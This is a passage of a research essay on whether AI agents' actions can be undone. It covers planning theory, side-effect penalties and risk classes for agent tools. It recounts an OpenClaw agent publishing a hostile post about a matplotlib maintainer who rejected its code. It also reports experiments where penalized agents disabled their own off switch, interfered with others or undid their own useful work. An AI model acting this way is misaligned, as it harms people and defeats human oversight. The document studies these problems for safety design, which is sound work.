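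The result applies only to a full undo, one that reverses every dependent action. The agent may still be able to repair part of the damage without anyone's help.

### Cancelling a sale by consent

People do cooperate in undoing things, of course. The supplier can ring the pizzeria, explain the mix-up and offer a refund, and the pizzeria may well agree. Consent supplies the step from "resold" back to "held" that the supplier-and-bakery model lacked:

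$$(\text{empty, corrected, resold}) \xrightarrow{\text{return, by agreement}} (\text{empty, corrected, held}).$$

The bakery gets its flour, which may be all it cares about. In the model, the state is now the same as if the agent had phoned before the resale. It differs from the starting state because the supplier now knows about the cancellation. The model also leaves out the pizzeria, which has learned that this supplier sometimes asks for its goods back.

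Gray took the idea of a transaction from contract law, and he would call the agreement a new transaction, not an undo. On his account, the parties can annul a contract only if it was illegal, and they adjust a bad one through further transactions that compensate for it. Bookkeepers likewise never alter an entry. They mark the error and add a balancing entry, so the supplier's accounts will show both a sale and a return.

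The other party, not the agent, also decides what to charge for consent. A pizzeria with a lunch menu to serve can ask for more than its money back, or refuse.

Sometimes the other party has agreed in advance to let an action be undone. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then calls off the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company that took it, so the agent can't abort it but can cancel the reservation. If the hotel's terms allow free cancellation until the day before, the agent can cancel until then without asking anyone. This case comes closest to the original definition of reversibility, and it is possible because the hotel made sure that nothing important would depend on the booking until the deadline.

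### An agent's attack on a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a post attacking a programmer, and many of the people who reacted left public accounts of what they did. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software for setting up language-model agents with access to online services. It had offered a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case the next day, notes that the change answered a request labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change because the task was meant for human contributors. DeepakNess reports in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent replied about 30 minutes later with a link to a post on its own website about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior".

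Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise, places the refusal on a Wednesday (February 11). The same day, the agent's account, crabby-rathbun (2026), listed its next steps in *Two Hours of War*, including watching whether Shambaugh responded and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

Shambaugh recounts most of what followed in his blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He reconstructed the agent's activity and found an unbroken 59-hour stretch, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. He puts the attack eight hours into that stretch. Before the stretch ended, the agent also published an apology but left the attack online.

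By then other people were reacting. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting an answer, so that anyone who looked him up would find his side too. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the attack. That figure is his own impression of comments about himself, but it fits the experiments on corrections, since an answer can't persuade people who never see it. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders most likely did it.

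On Friday afternoon, after the agent's apology, the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair. It attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site took the article down later that day, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to February 15, two days later, when the site published a retraction. In the retraction, *Editor’s Note* (2026), the editor said that an AI tool had made up the quotations. One of the article's two authors explained that he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Later that month, Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site had dismissed him.

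The retraction then caused a new misunderstanding. Shambaugh reports that some readers took its vague reference to the site's standards to mean that the story of the attack was false. He feared that others would too, so he asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and state exactly what was wrong with it.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media could not tell which was true from the information then available. The answer matters a great deal for who was at fault but very little for reversibility, because others reacted to the same text whoever wrote it.

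The operator shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request, but the consequences of the original dispute remained. The dispute itself had become pointless, because the maintainers had meanwhile concluded that the proposed speed-up was too fragile to be worth adding, no matter who submitted it.

If we apply the causal rule to this record, undoing the attack would mean first undoing the hostile comments, Shambaugh's answer, the article, its retraction and the reporter's dismissal. The dismissal is included because the article would not have existed without the attack. That doesn't make the agent to blame for the dismissal, since the reporter made his own mistake. Dependence here means only that one event had to happen before another could, so a full undo can include actions that were someone else's responsibility and actions that were right.

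The agent could have deleted its post when it apologised. Fewer people would then have read it, but Shambaugh's answer was already public, and others had written about the attack. Ars Technica removed its own article, but Shambaugh could still link to an archived copy.

He also had his own reasons to oppose a full undo. He wanted a public record of what happened, so he asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, to keep the agent's account. Like Gray's bookkeepers, he wanted the error marked and the original kept.

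## Undoing when responses are uncertain, unseen or delayed

The rule about dependent actions determines whose cooperation an undo requires, but not how likely those people are to cooperate. Applying it also requires a full record of what they have done. An agent that has just sent a supplier a mistaken email may have no such record and no assurance of help. It may not even know whether the supplier has opened the email or how soon the supplier will act on it. Planning theory has ways to handle uncertainty, hidden facts and delay, but its usual examples involve machinery and chance rather than people who make their own decisions.

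### Weak and strong reversal

If actions can have several outcomes, no fixed sequence of steps is sure to lead back to the earlier state. The agent needs a policy that chooses each step based on what has happened so far. Med, Chrpa and colleagues define two standards for such a policy in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can produce from state $s$, and let $\tau(\Pi,s')$ be the set of states in which policy $\Pi$ can stop if it starts from $s'$.

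- The action is weakly reversible in $s$ if, for some policy $\Pi$, $s$ belongs to $\tau(\Pi,s')$ for every $s'$ in $\delta(s,a)$. Whatever the action's outcome, some course of events leads back.
- It is strongly reversible in $s$ if, for some policy $\Pi$, $\tau(\Pi,s')=\{s\}$ for every $s'$ in $\delta(s,a)$, and $s$ remains reachable from every state the policy can get into. The agent can then stop nowhere except in $s$ and never loses the way back.

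Their example is airing a room, which opens both the door and the window. The window may close safely or break beyond repair, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window breaks only in a draught, the agent can first shut the door, retrying until it closes, and then close the window without risk. This makes airing the room strongly reversible, provided the door was shut to begin with. If the door was open, the agent would have to reopen it afterward.

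Asking the pizzeria to return the flour may fail, like closing the window in a draught. The owner may agree, which leads back to a state where the supplier has the flour, or may refuse. If a refusal is final, the agent has at most a weak reversal. If the agent can ask again, whether it has a stronger reversal depends on what it may assume about repeated requests.

### Budgets for recovery

An agent may also need a lot of resources to undo an action. Canonaco and colleagues attach a cost to each step and define two budgets. For the weak budget, which is optimistic about the agent's recovery, they find the lowest-cost successful route back from each possible outcome of the action, then take the highest of those costs. The strong budget is the cost of the longest route that the recovery policy might have to take.

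In their shopping example, the agent has an item in the cart and places an order. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item again and add it to the cart. Each step costs 1, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12. The agent doesn't control whether the order ships, so the lowest cost it can guarantee for undoing the order is 12.

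The worst-case cost of recovering from a shipped order has no upper limit, because the item can go out of stock between the search and the attempt to add it to the cart, and then the agent has to search again. Each attempt costs 2, so recovery costs $10 + 2n$ if the $n$th attempt succeeds, and $n$ can be any whole number. By contrast, adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because a single search gets the agent back even if the attempt fails.

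Canonaco and colleagues' cautious rule would therefore require the agent to ask a human before placing the order. Their model contains no probabilities, so it can't distinguish an item that is nearly always in stock from one that almost never is. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of undoing a shipped order is $10 + 2/p$, which is about 12.2 for $p = 0.9$ and 30 for $p = 0.1$. The worst-case cost is unbounded for both.

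They also tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Their method found a finite strong budget for 383 actions. For another 506, it found a policy that would eventually succeed but had no limit on its cost, and 504 of these came from a single set of problems. It showed that 158 actions were irreversible wherever the agent took them, and left 813 undecided. Even when no other people are involved, automatic tests often can't determine whether an action is safe to take.

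### Why repeated requests may never succeed

A policy that keeps trying to put an item in the cart counts as a strong reversal only under an assumption called fairness. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, distinguish two versions. In one, each possible outcome has a fixed, nonzero probability, which the planner need not know. In the other, if an agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. They show that the two versions can give different results for complicated goals but give the same result for reaching a target state. A policy reaches its target under fairness exactly when it does so with probability 1.

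Fairness is reasonable for a shop's stock, but a person may have made a decision and keep to it. Suppose the supplier thinks there is an 80% chance that the pizzeria's owner is open to persuasion, in which case each request has an even chance of success. Otherwise the owner will always refuse. The chance of getting the flour back within $n$ requests is

$$0.8\,(1-0.5^n),$$

which never exceeds 0.8. After three refusals, the chance that the owner is open to persuasion has fallen to $0.1/(0.1+0.2)$, or one third. A planner that treats refusal as bad luck would carry on asking with undiminished confidence.

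Fairness also fails when the owner remembers earlier requests. It concerns repeating the same action in the same state, but each remembered request puts the owner in a new state, so the chance of agreement can keep shrinking. If that chance is 1/4 for the first request and halves with each later one, every request could succeed, yet the chance that at least one does is only about 0.42, however many requests the agent makes. The memory that makes a retraction incomplete therefore also weakens the case for trying again.

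In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) built a planner that can treat some actions as fair and others as adversarial. If an action is adversarial, the plan has to succeed even if the outcome is unfavourable every time. A modeller could treat the shop's stock as fair and the owner's consent as adversarial. No plan that depends on consent would then count as strong, so the agent would need another way to get flour, such as buying it elsewhere. That might get the bakery through the morning, but it wouldn't reverse the sale.

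Their planner also accepts conditional assumptions, under which an action is fair only if the agent takes certain other actions a finite number of times. For example, requests might have a real chance as long as the supplier eventually stops threatening to sue. But treating consent as adversarial is too pessimistic, because many people would gladly help, and treating it as fair ignores the few who never will. An agent that can estimate how likely someone is to agree does better using that estimate.

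### Undoing a message that may or may not have been read

An agent that can't see the outcome of each step has to plan with a belief state, which represents what it considers possible. In the simplest version, this is a set of states. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the example of a father who has to collect a birthday present but doesn't know which of two post offices has the parcel. His belief state contains one state for each office.

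A more informative belief state is a probability distribution over states. It belongs to a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives a signal after each action but doesn't see the state itself. In the notation of Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, $\delta(s,a)(s',z)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces signal $z$. If the agent's belief was $b$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

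$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(s',z)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s} b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(s'',z)}.$$

The numerator adds up all the ways of arriving in $s'$ and receiving that signal. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the bakery's agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the supplier having read the cancellation, and that the supplier's software returns a receipt for three quarters of the emails it opens. If a receipt arrives, the agent knows that the supplier opened the email. If none arrives, the probability falls to

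$$\frac{0.6\times 0.25}{0.6\times 0.25+0.4}\approx 0.27.$$

Silence is therefore weak evidence that the email is unread. The agent still has to act, and the best action if the email is unread is a poor one if the supplier has read it. In the following table, the supplier hasn't yet resold the flour.

| The agent's plan | If the email is unread | If the supplier has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the email and say nothing | Everything is as it was | The supplier still thinks the order is cancelled |
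| Delete the email and phone | The supplier hears of a mistake it would never have noticed | The supplier knows the order stands |
| Delete the email, find out whether the supplier read it, and phone only if so | Everything is as it was | The supplier knows the order stands |

The last plan is the best of the three, and it depends on deleting the email before checking whether the supplier has read it. If the agent checks first, the supplier may read the email before the agent deletes it. After deletion, the supplier can't open the email, so the result of the check can't change. The plan restores the starting state if the email was unread, and otherwise only corrects the supplier's belief.

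If the agent can't find out whether the supplier has read the email, it has to weigh the risks. Suppose losing the flour would be ten times as bad as revealing the mistake to a supplier who hadn't seen it. If the probability that the supplier has read the email is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ from staying silent and $1-p$ from phoning. The agent should phone if $p$ is above 1/11, and 0.27 is well above that. Phoning protects the flour but gives up the chance of a complete undo.

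Sometimes the agent also doesn't know which state to restore. Med and colleagues give the example of a coin toss. If the agent knows which side was up before the toss, it can undo the toss by tossing again until that side shows. Without that knowledge, no single policy works for both heads and tails, because the coin's current position doesn't reveal which side was up before. Similarly, an agent that never knew what the supplier believed before the email doesn't know which belief to restore.

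### Contingent undo plans

A contingent plan contains observations and branches on the results. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues test whether an action is undoable by having a contingent planner solve a specially built problem. One application was cloud management, where an administrator may have to restart a server and can lose settings that the available commands can't restore.

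The planner starts with a belief state containing every state that the action could have produced, and it must get from each of them back to the state before the action. For each variable that the action leaves alone, the problem records whether the variable was true at the start and whether it now has its starting value. A plan may therefore change such a variable along the way, as long as it restores the original value by the end. The action erases the old values of the variables it overwrites, so the method treats every possible combination of those values as a separate planning problem. Daum and colleagues proved that an action is undoable from every state in which the agent can take it if and only if all of these problems have a solution.

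An undo plan sometimes has to branch. In one test problem, an agent switches off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the agent has to point the satellite at a calibration target. How it does that depends on which direction the satellite is already pointing, so the undo plan has a branch for each direction.

This theorem doesn't settle whether the bakery's agent can undo its email, however, because the plan may observe any variable that the original action didn't change. Sending an email doesn't in itself change what the supplier believes, so the plan could look up the supplier's belief, which the bakery's agent can't do. Observations in this framework also change nothing, but asking "did you see my email?" tells the supplier that there was one. And the variables change only when the plan changes them, while a real supplier may open the email at any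 moment.

Daum and colleagues also define a more lenient standard, rectifiability, which only requires the agent to reach a state where everything that was true before is true again. Additional facts are harmless if no action or goal requires them to be false. In one of their test problems, rewinding a film meets this standard, even though it will always be true afterwards that somebody has rewound the film. Whether sending a message meets it depends on how the modeller describes knowledge. If the model uses the fact "the supplier knows about the cancellation", the email only adds a fact and would count as harmless. If the model instead uses "the supplier has never heard of a cancellation", the email makes that fact false, and no plan can make it true again.

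### Modelling the supplier as well as the flour

An ordinary POMDP treats the supplier as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for what it will do. An interactive POMDP adds a model of the supplier to the state, including what the supplier believes and wants. The agent's belief is then a joint distribution over the condition of the world and the kind of supplier it is dealing with.

Suppose the supplier is equally likely to be careful or hasty. A careful supplier phones the bakery as soon as it reads a cancellation, while a hasty one resells the flour without telling the bakery. The agent believes there is a 60% chance that the supplier has read the email by now, and nobody has phoned.

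| Kind of supplier | Has it read the email? | Probability ignoring the silence | Probability given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Careful | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hasty | No | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Hasty | Yes | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The silence rules out a careful supplier that has read the email. The probability that the supplier has read it falls from 0.6 to 0.43, but the probability that the supplier is hasty rises from 0.5 to 0.71, so the agent has more reason to expect the worst if the supplier does read it. An agent that tracked only whether the supplier had read the email would miss this added risk.

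A fuller model also gives the supplier beliefs about the agent. If the supplier saw the subject line before the agent deleted the email, it may conclude that the bakery changed its mind or that its own mailbox is faulty, depending on what it thinks the agent would do. The agent therefore needs beliefs about the supplier's beliefs about the agent, and this nesting can continue indefinitely. Even one level is hard to model, because the supplier could hold any of infinitely many probability distributions. Modellers can stop at a chosen depth and assume that the other party at the lowest level follows a fixed rule, as the careful and hasty suppliers do here.

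### Deciding whether a return is possible

Partial observability also makes it harder to determine whether the agent can get back at all. The following table compares how hard three questions are when the model lists every state explicitly.

| Can the agent reach the target state... | If it sees the whole state | If it sees only part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| with some probability above zero? | Simple graph search | Simple graph search |
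| with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time in the worst case |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Same answer as for probability 1 | Undecidable |

The first row corresponds to weak reversal. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) points out that what the agent can see makes no difference here, because a lucky guess at every step is enough. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model, however long it runs. Asadi and colleagues note that approximating the agent's best chance of success is also undecidable.

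The last two questions can have different answers. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, explain the difference with an agent that sees nothing and can only wait or commit. In a version of this example about undoing, an agent wants to restore an old copy of a shared page while a colleague is working on it. If it restores the page before the colleague finishes, it permanently destroys their work. Each minute there is an even chance that the colleague finishes, but the agent can't see it happen. If the agent waits $n$ minutes before restoring the page, it succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is about 0.999 after ten minutes. The agent can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes by waiting longer, but it can't guarantee success, because any finite wait leaves some chance of failure and waiting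 forever means never restoring the page.

This case is easy to work out, but the undecidability result means that no general method can recognise all such cases. Asadi and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that the question is NP-complete for agents with a small, fixed amount of memory. For these agents, it is therefore decidable, and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The agent in the example doesn't need a clock. If it restores the page with probability 1/100 each minute and otherwise waits, it succeeds about 98% of the time, though it will usually wait much longer than necessary.

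More information also helps. Asadi and colleagues' 2025 paper studies models in which the agent has some chance of learning the exact state each time it enters one. All three questions then have algorithms that take at most exponential time, and success with probability close to 1 is possible only if success with probability 1 is possible too. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) also gives exact methods for two classes of models in which the agent is sure to learn the full state eventually. A read receipt provides only a little of this information. It shows that somebody opened the email, whereas these results require the agent to learn everything in the state, including what the supplier concluded from the email.

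The general problem is at least as hard when the agent must also reason about other people's beliefs, because an interactive POMDP in which the other party never acts is an ordinary POMDP. No algorithm can decide, for every ordinary POMDP, whether an agent can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so no algorithm can decide this for every interactive POMDP.

Preventing harm can be easier to analyse than repairing it. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) reports that an algorithm can determine whether an agent can avoid a set of bad states forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but that no algorithm can do the same for reaching a good state.

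Checking whether an action can be undone is hard even when the planner can see everything. Planners usually describe a world with variables instead of a list of states, and thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved that, for such descriptions, checking for weak reversal is as hard as ordinary planning, while checking for strong reversal takes exponential time in the worst case. For action templates that cover any number of objects, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some of the tasks involved are undecidable.

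These results concern the hardest cases, and a designer may well be able to analyse a model with one supplier and one email. But they rule out a general-purpose check that an agent could run before every action to learn whether it can almost certainly return to the earlier state.

### Reading times and the lag before anyone notices

The chance of a complete undo also shrinks with time. Suppose that each recipient takes ten minutes on average to read an email, and that an email that is still unread is equally likely to be read in any given minute. The probability that one recipient hasn't read it after $t$ minutes is then $e^{-t/10}$. After five minutes this is $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$. If the agent sent the email to five people who read independently, the probability that none of them has read it is

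$$0.61^5\approx e^{-2.5}\approx 0.08.$$

If an agent has a 0.61 chance of recalling an email before one person reads it, and five people read their email independently, the agent has about one chance in twelve of recalling it before any of them reads it. On average, two of the five will have read it. If the five sit in the same room and all read the email as soon as one of them mentions it, the agent's chance could be closer to 0.61.

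Five minutes is also optimistic, because the total delay includes the time the agent takes to notice its mistake after sending the email. If noticing takes 15 minutes and the recall another five, the total is 20. The table shows how the chances change. The last column assumes that the supplier takes another hour on average to resell the flour after reading the email, with the same kind of randomness.

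| Minutes since sending | One recipient hasn't read it | None of five has read it | The supplier hasn't resold the flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.002 | Practically 0 | 0.44 |

The agent has much longer to save the flour than to stop the supplier from learning of the cancellation. After 20 minutes it has probably missed the earlier deadline, but a phone call will probably still prevent the resale. A designer who tracked only whether the email was unread would give up on the flour far too early.

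The average lag isn't enough to calculate these chances. If noticing takes exactly 15 minutes every time, the probability that one recipient hasn't read the email by the time of the recall is 0.14. If it takes 15 minutes on average but varies in the same way as the reading times, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+15/10}\times e^{-0.5}\approx 0.24.$$

For five recipients, the chance of a successful recall rises from 0.00005 to about 0.01. Almost all successful recalls occur when the agent happens to notice its mistake quickly. An automatic check that catches half of all mistakes within seconds may therefore lead to more successful recalls than one that catches every mistake after ten minutes.

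The calculation depends on invented reading times, and real ones probably don't follow such a simple curve. People at their desks may open an email within a minute, but those who have gone home won't see it until morning. So an agent that emails a supplier at midnight has hours to take it back, while one that sends the email at nine in the morning may have almost no time.

### Comparing simulated futures

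Delay is also a problem for penalties that discourage side effects. One version of relative reachability compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. Right after the agent sends the cancellation email, the supplier still has the flour in both states. By the time the supplier resells the flour, the email is an earlier step that both states include. The flour is gone in both, so the agent never receives a penalty for losing it.

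Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the same problem with a vase. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has done no damage yet, and when the vase falls off the end two steps later, the penalty misses it. Their remedy is to simulate two futures at the moment of the action. One starts from the present state and the other from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent does nothing further in either of them. For each possible target state $x$, they average how reachable it is over the course of a future:

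$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_k;x).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps after $s$, $R$ is reachability as before, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The penalty is the usual average loss over all target states, with $RV_x$ replacing reachability at a single moment.

Take one target state in which the supplier still has the flour, and suppose the agent can reach it until the supplier resells the flour two steps after the email. Under the undiscounted version of $R$, reachability is 1 before the resale and 0 afterward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the average reachability is 1 without the email and $0.1\times(1+0.9)=0.19$ with it, so the loss is 0.81. Comparing the two futures at a single later moment would be simpler, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that moment.

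An effect that arrives after $K$ steps contributes a loss of $\gamma^K$. If a step is one minute and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a resale after an hour contributes about 0.002, which would hardly discourage the agent from sending the email. With $\gamma=0.999$, the same resale contributes 0.94. A designer therefore has to account for human responses that may take days when choosing the discount factor.

The simulation also has to predict what people will do, and the penalty is only as accurate as those predictions. Simulating a conveyor belt only requires its speed, but simulating the supplier requires a model of when it reads its email, what it concludes and how it acts. If the simulated supplier never opens its email, the flour is safe in both futures and the penalty doesn't count the resale. If the supplier is equally likely to be careful or hasty, and only the hasty kind resells the flour after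 two steps, the loss is half of 0.81, or about 0.41.

Doing nothing is also harder to define around people. Krakovna and colleagues assume a "do nothing" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A vase doesn't respond to that, but a supplier that expects an order every Monday may sell the flour to someone else if none arrives. The agent also does nothing further in either simulated future, so the penalty treats an email that it could easily correct a minute later like one that it will never correct.

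## What can count as undone after others have acted

Once the supplier has read the bakery's mistaken cancellation, nobody can restore the exact state of the world before the email. If the flour arrives anyway, the bakery's owner may still feel that the mistake has been undone. Whether it has depends on the definition. Undoing can mean returning to a baseline, reaching a state that matches the earlier one in the respects that matter, compensating for effects nobody can remove, or leaving people able to do what they could do before.

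The definitions disagree about how the flour mistake might end:

| How it ends | Return to the starting state | Match on flour and order | Compensation | Abilities preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the email unread | Yes | Yes | None needed | Yes |
| Supplier reads it, agent phones before the resale | No | Yes | Yes, if the supplier accepts the correction | Yes |
| Supplier resells, pizzeria returns the flour for a fee | No | Yes | Yes, if everyone accepts the terms | For the bakery, perhaps not for the pizzeria |
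| Supplier resells, agent buys flour elsewhere | No | No | Yes, if the bakery accepts the substitute | Yes |

### Three baselines

Designers can measure side effects against several baselines, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three. Suppose that the agent cancels the order at 9:00, and that the supplier would otherwise have delivered the flour at 11:00. At noon, the baselines are these:

| Baseline | Where the flour is in the baseline at noon |
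|---|---|
| Starting state: the world when the agent began | In the supplier's warehouse, set aside for the bakery |
| Inaction: the world if the agent had never done anything | At the bakery |
| Stepwise inaction: the world if the agent had done nothing at its latest step | At the pizzeria, as in reality |

The simplest target for undoing an action is the starting state. But by noon nobody wants to return to it, because the flour would have left the warehouse by then even if the email had never been sent.

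The inaction baseline is closest to what the bakery would mean by undoing the mistake. Its main fault is that it can give an agent an incentive to reverse its own useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In one of their tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a change. Under most of the penalties that also applied to reversible changes, the agent took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if a user asks an office agent to cancel a duplicate order, the baseline still contains the duplicate, so the agent could lower its penalty by placing the order again.

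Stepwise inaction removes that incentive because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline for the same reason, and because an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty. But the baseline also removes any reason to repair a mistake, because once the cancellation is in the past, the baseline includes it. In the three-variable model of the email, suppose the supplier has read the message and still has the flour. If the states are compared at that moment without discounting, silence has a penalty of 0 and a phone call has a penalty of 0.6, because the call rules out six of the model's ten states.

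Reordering an unwanted duplicate and rescuing a wanted order both bring the world back toward the inaction baseline. They differ only in what the user wants, which none of the baselines includes.

Inaction is also a poor baseline when doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, if the supplier is about to stop supplying the bakery over an unpaid invoice, an agent that loses the supplier by sending an insulting email has done no worse than the baseline.

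### Clinginess

An agent that loses reward whenever the world departs from a baseline has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Researchers call this clinginess, or interference, and the agent that took sushi off a conveyor belt is an example. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led to this behaviour. A simpler penalty, for being unable to return to the exact starting state, did not lead to it, because that penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and the agent could not reduce it by interfering.

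A clingy bakery agent would have a reason to block ordinary deliveries, because once the bakery has baked the flour, no one can put it back in the warehouse.

The inaction baseline solves this for events the agent plays no part in, since they happen in the baseline too, but not for people's reactions to the agent. The pizzeria has a lunch menu only because of the cancellation, so the menu departs from the baseline, and the agent could reduce its penalty by preventing the pizzeria from offering it.

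Penalizing an agent for other people's reactions gives it a reason to control those people. A designer could instead exempt other people's decisions from the penalty, but then the agent could do damage through them. For example, it would incur no penalty for persuading the supplier to drop the bakery, because the supplier made the decision.

A clingy agent may also interfere with the people in charge of it. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, it did so when relative reachability or attainable utility penalized only losses. The agent can reach more if it stays on than if somebody switches it off, and those penalties ignored that gain. Penalizing gains as well prevented this, but it can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

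### Restoring the start can erase other people's work

A clingy agent stops people from making changes, while an agent that restores an earlier state can destroy changes they have already made. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this second problem with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterward, and then one of three procedures tried to remove the agent's edit. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

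| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edit to another paragraph | Later edit erased | Procedure stops, both edits remain | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Edit to the same line | Later edit erased | Procedure stops, both edits remain | Procedure stops, both edits remain |

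Restoring the saved copy always returned the file to its starting state, but it also destroyed any edits people had made in the meantime.

A database test gave the same result. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. By the standard of returning to the start, this was a perfect undo because the database matched its starting state exactly, but the new row was lost.

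Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, software that stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, the usual undo command removed the contributor's commit from the current history instead of the agent's, though the contributor's file survived on disk.

More selective procedures did better. The agent could restore a database row's old value only if nobody had changed that row since. This procedure restored the old value when the later change was to a different row, and kept the newer value when the change was to the same row. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should check both that the mistaken effect is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

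The supplier would make the same mistake if it restored a 9:00 backup of its books to bring back the bakery's reservation. Doing so would also delete the record of the pizzeria's purchase, even though the flour would still be at the pizzeria.

### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The principal, the party whose authority the agent uses, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
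3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The bakery's email fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, even if the supplier never opens it. Once the supplier has read it, the email also fails the other two, because the bakery has no record of what the supplier believed before and no way to restore that belief.

Exact restoration is the second of five classes into which they sort agents' actions:

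| Class | When an action belongs in it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | It meets all three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
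| R4, irreversible | It discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action's worst effect determines its class, and any action the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. Whoever runs the agent can move some actions to a lower class for a documented reason, but deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4. The rule is looser for incidental notifications, such as when moving a calendar entry also alerts the participants. The class then depends on whether the agent can restore the entry, even though the participants have learned something either way.

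Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, using AI to help draft the labels. They put 115 of the tools in R4 and 31 in R1. Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of 150. Sufi's ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools, were more severe for 67 and were less severe for six.

The disagreement was greatest for restorable actions. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would observe the change and who could reverse it. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, so this wasn't an independent check. Still, it shows how much a label can depend on whether the person assigning it thinks about observers.

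To see how often such a system would interrupt people, researchers applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The system would have asked a human before all 29, while a simple rule that asks before every change would have asked before 18. The system would have asked in the other 11 cases only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

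The recovery experiments used invented files and had no real observers, and people's edits came one at a time. The experiments therefore did not test the condition in the definition that matters most for the supplier, which is that no outsider has seen the change.

### Returning in the respects that matter
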